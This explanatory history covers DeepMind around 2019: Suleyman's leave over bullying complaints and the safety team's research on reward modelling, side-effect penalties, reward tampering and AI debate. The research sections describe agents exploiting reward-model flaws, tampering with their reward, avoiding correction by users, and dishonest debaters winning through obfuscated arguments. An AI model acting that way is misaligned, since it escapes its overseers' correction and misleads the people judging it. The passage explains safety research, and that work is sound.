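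Suleyman told the *Journal* that he accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style was at times "not constructive". "I apologize unequivocally to those who were affected," he added. He did not use the word "bullying". Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist who had served on the health review panel, welcomed the apology and said that companies must take such claims seriously, but that from her own dealings with Suleyman she was still "a big fan". An anonymous source told CNBC that a member of the same panel had received a number of complaints about Suleyman.

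In August 2021 Insider published a longer investigation. Business Insider's newsletter *Trouble at Google's DeepMind and tech workers not going back* (2021) said that DeepMind's inquiry had followed years of internal complaints. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* summarises the allegations as bullying and public humiliation. At least two cases reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Tech Brew also dates the start of the leave to July 2019, a month before it became public. The settlements suggest that DeepMind knew of serious complaints, but they do not establish what happened. The companies' joint statement had not mentioned any complaints.

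Mallaby's book adds that the investigation produced a report of about 25 pages, which found misconduct. The companies did not disclose any such finding in 2021. If Mallaby is right, their phrase "concerns about management style" understated what the investigators found.

The public evidence supports the complaints as the reason for Suleyman's leave much better than it supports the original explanation, a rest after ten busy years. Google and DeepMind have confirmed that concerns were raised, that an outside lawyer investigated them, and that Suleyman's management role was limited. They did not say publicly that the investigation caused the leave, but their statement and Mallaby's account make it the most likely reason. The disputes over health data and independence may also have made it easier for DeepMind to let him go, although there is no direct evidence of this.

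People also disagreed about whether the Google job was a promotion. Tech Brew called it one, because Suleyman became a vice-president with only two layers of management between him and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It contrasted this with Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team and produced research critical of large language models. The companies described Suleyman's job as an "individual contributor role" in AI policy and regulation, and Mallaby says that he no longer had staff to manage.

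He also sat on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal body that Bloomberg described as an AI ethics board "with actual power". Tech Brew presents him as joining after his leave, but he was already a member if the council was the internal group that Turner and Bergen had described in August 2019.

### Who led DeepMind afterwards

Hassabis remained chief executive. In the post announcing Suleyman's departure, he named two people who did much of the work of running DeepMind. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, had joined in April 2018 after working at Intel, the investment firm Kleiner Perkins and the education company Coursera. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the vice-president of research, had worked on many of DeepMind's best-known systems, including one that learned to play Atari games. Hassabis did not name a new head of the Applied division in the post.

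Kavukcuoglu took over the daily leadership of Google DeepMind from Hassabis in August 2026. The laboratory had taken that name after merging with another Google research group in 2023. Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai as a senior vice-president, without the title of chief executive, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Hassabis said he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI came closer. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* also reported a delayed AI model, low morale and the loss of several leading researchers.

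Suleyman left Google in January 2022 for the investment firm Greylock, according to Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*. He later co-founded Inflection AI and became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024. GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec* reported that Microsoft narrowed his job in March 2026 to building advanced models and pursuing superintelligence. He still held that job in December, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, reported his view that AI systems are not conscious.

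## The safety team, its research and its new members

While Suleyman's ethics work dealt with how companies and governments use AI, DeepMind's safety team worked on the technical problem that an AI system can earn all the reward its designers offer and still do something nobody wanted. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot will knock over the vase unless it loses points for breaking it, and its designers cannot list every object it should leave alone.

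AlphaStar largely avoided this problem because a game of StarCraft has a clear winner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that answering emails or running a business has no such clear result. Designers also want to leave room for solutions they would not have thought of, like the famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended. But they don't want to reward a system for exploiting a bug in its simulator.

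### From human preferences to reward modelling

Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna joined DeepMind in 2016. The next year Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked with researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, on learning from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and an agent trained to do what it predicted they would prefer. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily describe, such as a simulated robot's backflip.

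In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided safety into three areas. Specification means giving a system the right objective, robustness means keeping it safe in unexpected conditions or under attack, and assurance means being able to monitor and control it. DeepMind's safety claims for AlphaStar's League were about robustness, while the papers below are mostly about specification.

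In November 2018 Leike and five co-authors turned the work on preferences into a broader research agenda called reward modelling. It works as follows:

1. A user watches an agent and gives feedback, for example by choosing the better of two attempts.
2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict this feedback.
3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward.
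4. The user judges the agent's new behaviour, which improves the reward model, and the cycle continues.

The user only has to recognise a good result, so the agent could learn to do things the user cannot. This assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption fails for some tasks. If the answer is just "yes" or "no", checking it can be as hard as finding it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

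Some results are too complex for a person to judge even with an explanation. For these, the agenda proposes recursive reward modelling, in which earlier agents help the user judge later ones. Suppose a user wants an agent to write long technical reports. The user first trains one helper to check calculations and another to check whether sources support the claims based on them. Both jobs are simple enough for the user to judge directly. With the two helpers, the user can judge whole reports and so train the report-writing agent, which can then help with a harder task.

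A fault in a helper could pass unnoticed into every agent trained with its help. An agent can also learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. In 2026, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving compared this to a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent, learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Leike and his co-authors did not promise that their approach would work, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow.

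### Side effects, tampering and unseen dangers

Reward modelling needs a lot of feedback, and people may forget to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty that discourages damage without a list of things to protect. Their paper first appeared in June 2018, and a later version compares the method with work from 2019. At each step, the agent receives

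r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, d measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase because the detour loses it little reward, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

To measure d, Krakovna and her co-authors proposed relative reachability:

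d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can ever reach y from x and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

They tested this in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move the box. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could restore the exact baseline state. It couldn't after either push, so both pushes received the maximum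 penalty and the agent took the short route.

Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more than the push to the right. In a world with 100 states, the corner push might make 60 of them unreachable and the push to the right 10. With β = 30, the penalties would be 18 points and 3 points, and the 15-point difference would more than justify a couple of extra moves. In the actual test, agents with this penalty took the safe route and scored close to the maximum.

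The choice of baseline matters too. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent should leave the sushi alone. In a third, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The table shows how agents using relative reachability behaved when R also fell with the number of steps needed.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
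|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Rescues the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Leaves the sushi | Rescues the vase |

With the last baseline, the agent avoided all the bad behaviour in these three worlds. But the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in a world much larger than a gridworld. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so the penalty would ignore a smaller accident such as spilling coffee.

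A well-designed reward is no use if the agent can change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's decisions, the state of the world and the reward affect one another. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that thing to its reward. If the reward function lies on such a path, the agent may gain by tampering with it.

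The main example is a gridworld in which the designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, or step on two tiles that change the value of each object between −1 and +1. The table shows the best strategy for four kinds of agent.

| How the agent chooses its actions | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
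| Uses its present reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores possible changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intended | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The second agent does not tamper with its reward, but it also prevents people from correcting it. The last two designs avoid this, but only under certain assumptions. The agent that tries to learn the user's intentions could still have reason to get information in ways the user would hate, such as forceful interrogation. These are mathematical results about ideal agents, and Everitt and colleagues do not show that a trained neural network would behave like one.

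Another difficulty is that an agent normally learns what is dangerous by doing it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, December 2019) describes a way to avoid this. Siddharth Reddy of the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Leike and Legg were among the co-authors. The system, ReQueST, first builds a model of its environment from random exploration. It then uses the model to invent behaviours and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

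ReQueST looks for four kinds of behaviour: those whose predicted reward is most uncertain, those predicted to be very good, those predicted to be very bad, and those unlike anything the user has labelled. The behaviours predicted to be very good help expose loopholes, because the user can spot ones that are actually bad.

In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It trained near the goal, where it would rarely come across the trap, but started near the trap in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents that had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST also did better at recognising handwritten digits and driving in a simple racing game.

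These results are weaker than the figures suggest. The users were simulated by programs that had access to the true reward and never got tired or misunderstood a question. Reddy and colleagues also designed the navigation test as a check in which a method that could ask about any location should win. The random exploration at the start could be dangerous in the real world, although the researchers suggest using recordings of experts behaving safely instead.

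### Geoffrey Irving and debate

Irving had worked on computer graphics before AI. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, a short biography, lists a doctorate from Stanford, screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL•E*, and research at Google Brain on using neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI, Irving led the Reflection Team, which tried to teach AI systems what humans want by asking people questions.

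Irving was still at OpenAI on 24 April 2019. Irving's slides for a talk that day, *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), describe DeepMind's recursive reward modelling as closely related to OpenAI's own proposals, so the move to DeepMind did not require a change of subject. Irving later wrote on a forum, "I left OpenAI in 2019 for DeepMind", which places the move between late April and December. In the same comment, Irving said that people with inside experience and a negative impression, Irving included, felt constrained in what they could say publicly. That suggests some dissatisfaction with OpenAI but does not indicate its cause.

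Irving was best known in safety research for debate, a training method he had proposed with Christiano and Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. Both train by self-play, as AlphaStar did. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which should make honesty the winning strategy.

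Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge cannot count them all, but Alice can give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob can choose the half he thinks is wrong. After about 20 rounds of halving, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

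Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge with limited time who checks a single answer can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. The proof assumes the debaters always find the best argument, which real AI systems do not always do.

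Their experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a neural network in place of the human judge. Two debaters, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge correctly identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent from six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. This shows that competition can direct a weak judge to useful evidence. But the debaters could not fake pixels, whereas in an ordinary debate they can make false statements.

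Whether debate works in practice also depends on human judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a colleague at OpenAI, argued that researchers should study debates between people, with a human judge, before the AI systems were ready. Irving guessed that judges had to be above some threshold of ability for debate to keep much stronger AI systems honest, and that below it debate would fail or even end in disaster. He thought people might be close to this threshold, so it was important to measure how well they judged. This work called for experience with human experiments, and OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists.

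Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran debate experiments with physics questions. She found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but one remained. The dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and then challenge the honest debater to point it out. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving's slides had already described a similar problem, in which Alice says there are no black swans because Bob would have found one. His failure to find one is good evidence only if he is very good at looking.

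Later experiments had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not significantly help people answer questions about a story they had little time to read. That year Irving told the podcast AXRP, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the full system, with long debates over many rounds, still did not exist. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate did help when the judges could not read the story at all, could question the debaters and could let the debate run longer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain from training AI systems to debate.

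In June 2025 Irving posted a new version of debate, called prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A year later, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to the problem, and that AI systems' accuracy dropped sharply after a few turns of debate. Debate is still a research idea with some encouraging results, and nobody has shown that it can supervise an AI system much more capable than its judge.

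### How large was the team?

DeepMind does not appear to have published a headcount for its safety team in 2019, but the four DeepMind papers discussed above allow a rough estimate. Apart from interns, nine people at the company wrote them: Leike, Krakovna, Legg, Martic, Maini, Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter. Irving brings the total to ten, a little over 1 per cent of a workforce of about 840.

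This count is unreliable because Legg was a founder with other duties, Hutter's link with DeepMind appears in a March 2021 version of the tampering paper, and some members of the team may not have worked on these papers. Irving's arrival shows that the team could attract a senior researcher from a rival, but without figures for everyone who joined and left, it is impossible to say how much the team grew in 2019.

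DeepMind's safety research later expanded beyond one small group. Irving led its Scalable Alignment Team, which also worked on the safety of large language models. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. In February 2024 Google DeepMind set up a larger organisation called AI Safety and Alignment under Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the ReQueST paper.

### Should safety researchers work inside AI companies?

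One objection to such teams is that a laboratory racing to build AGI can point to its safety researchers when politicians or potential recruits ask whether it is being careful, even if those researchers have no power to stop a project. Their work can also speed up the race. Learning from human preferences, for example, became a standard step in training chatbots and made them more useful to customers as well as safer.

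Irving accepts part of this objection in *Why I joined AISI*, writing that technical safety work in laboratories also speeds up AI in general. The benefits often outweigh this drawback, Irving writes, but the arguments were "uneasy to live in day to day". Irving also told TIME in *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) that economic pressure makes it hard for laboratories to put safety first, even when they want to.

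People usually reply that researchers inside a company get access to its best models and some influence over how it trains them. Irving's experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, shows why access is useful. The team had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Researchers who only see a finished product may miss this kind of failure or be unable to tell which stage of training caused it.

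The case that the safety team influenced DeepMind's decisions is weaker, at least for 2019. There is no public evidence that the team could block a project or that its advice changed a major decision, and the founders' attempts to get an independent board had failed. Much of a safety team's influence would be invisible from outside, so this doesn't prove that the team was a cover, but it does mean that the argument for the team rests mainly on its research.

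Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 thinking that most useful technical safety research belonged inside AI companies, but called this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, a post from May 2026. Some experiments need a company's most advanced models, but safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a narrow range of ideas, partly because of groupthink. Irving told 80,000 Hours that many of these researchers should move to governments or non-profit groups, where one more person would add more, but that it would probably be bad if they all left. This is a sensible middle position, though Irving had an interest in it, having just started an organisation that was recruiting researchers.

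Irving joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In the May 2026 post, Irving announced a return to California for family reasons. Irving then co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to work on the mathematical theory of alignment, which Irving says the large laboratories neglect. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.
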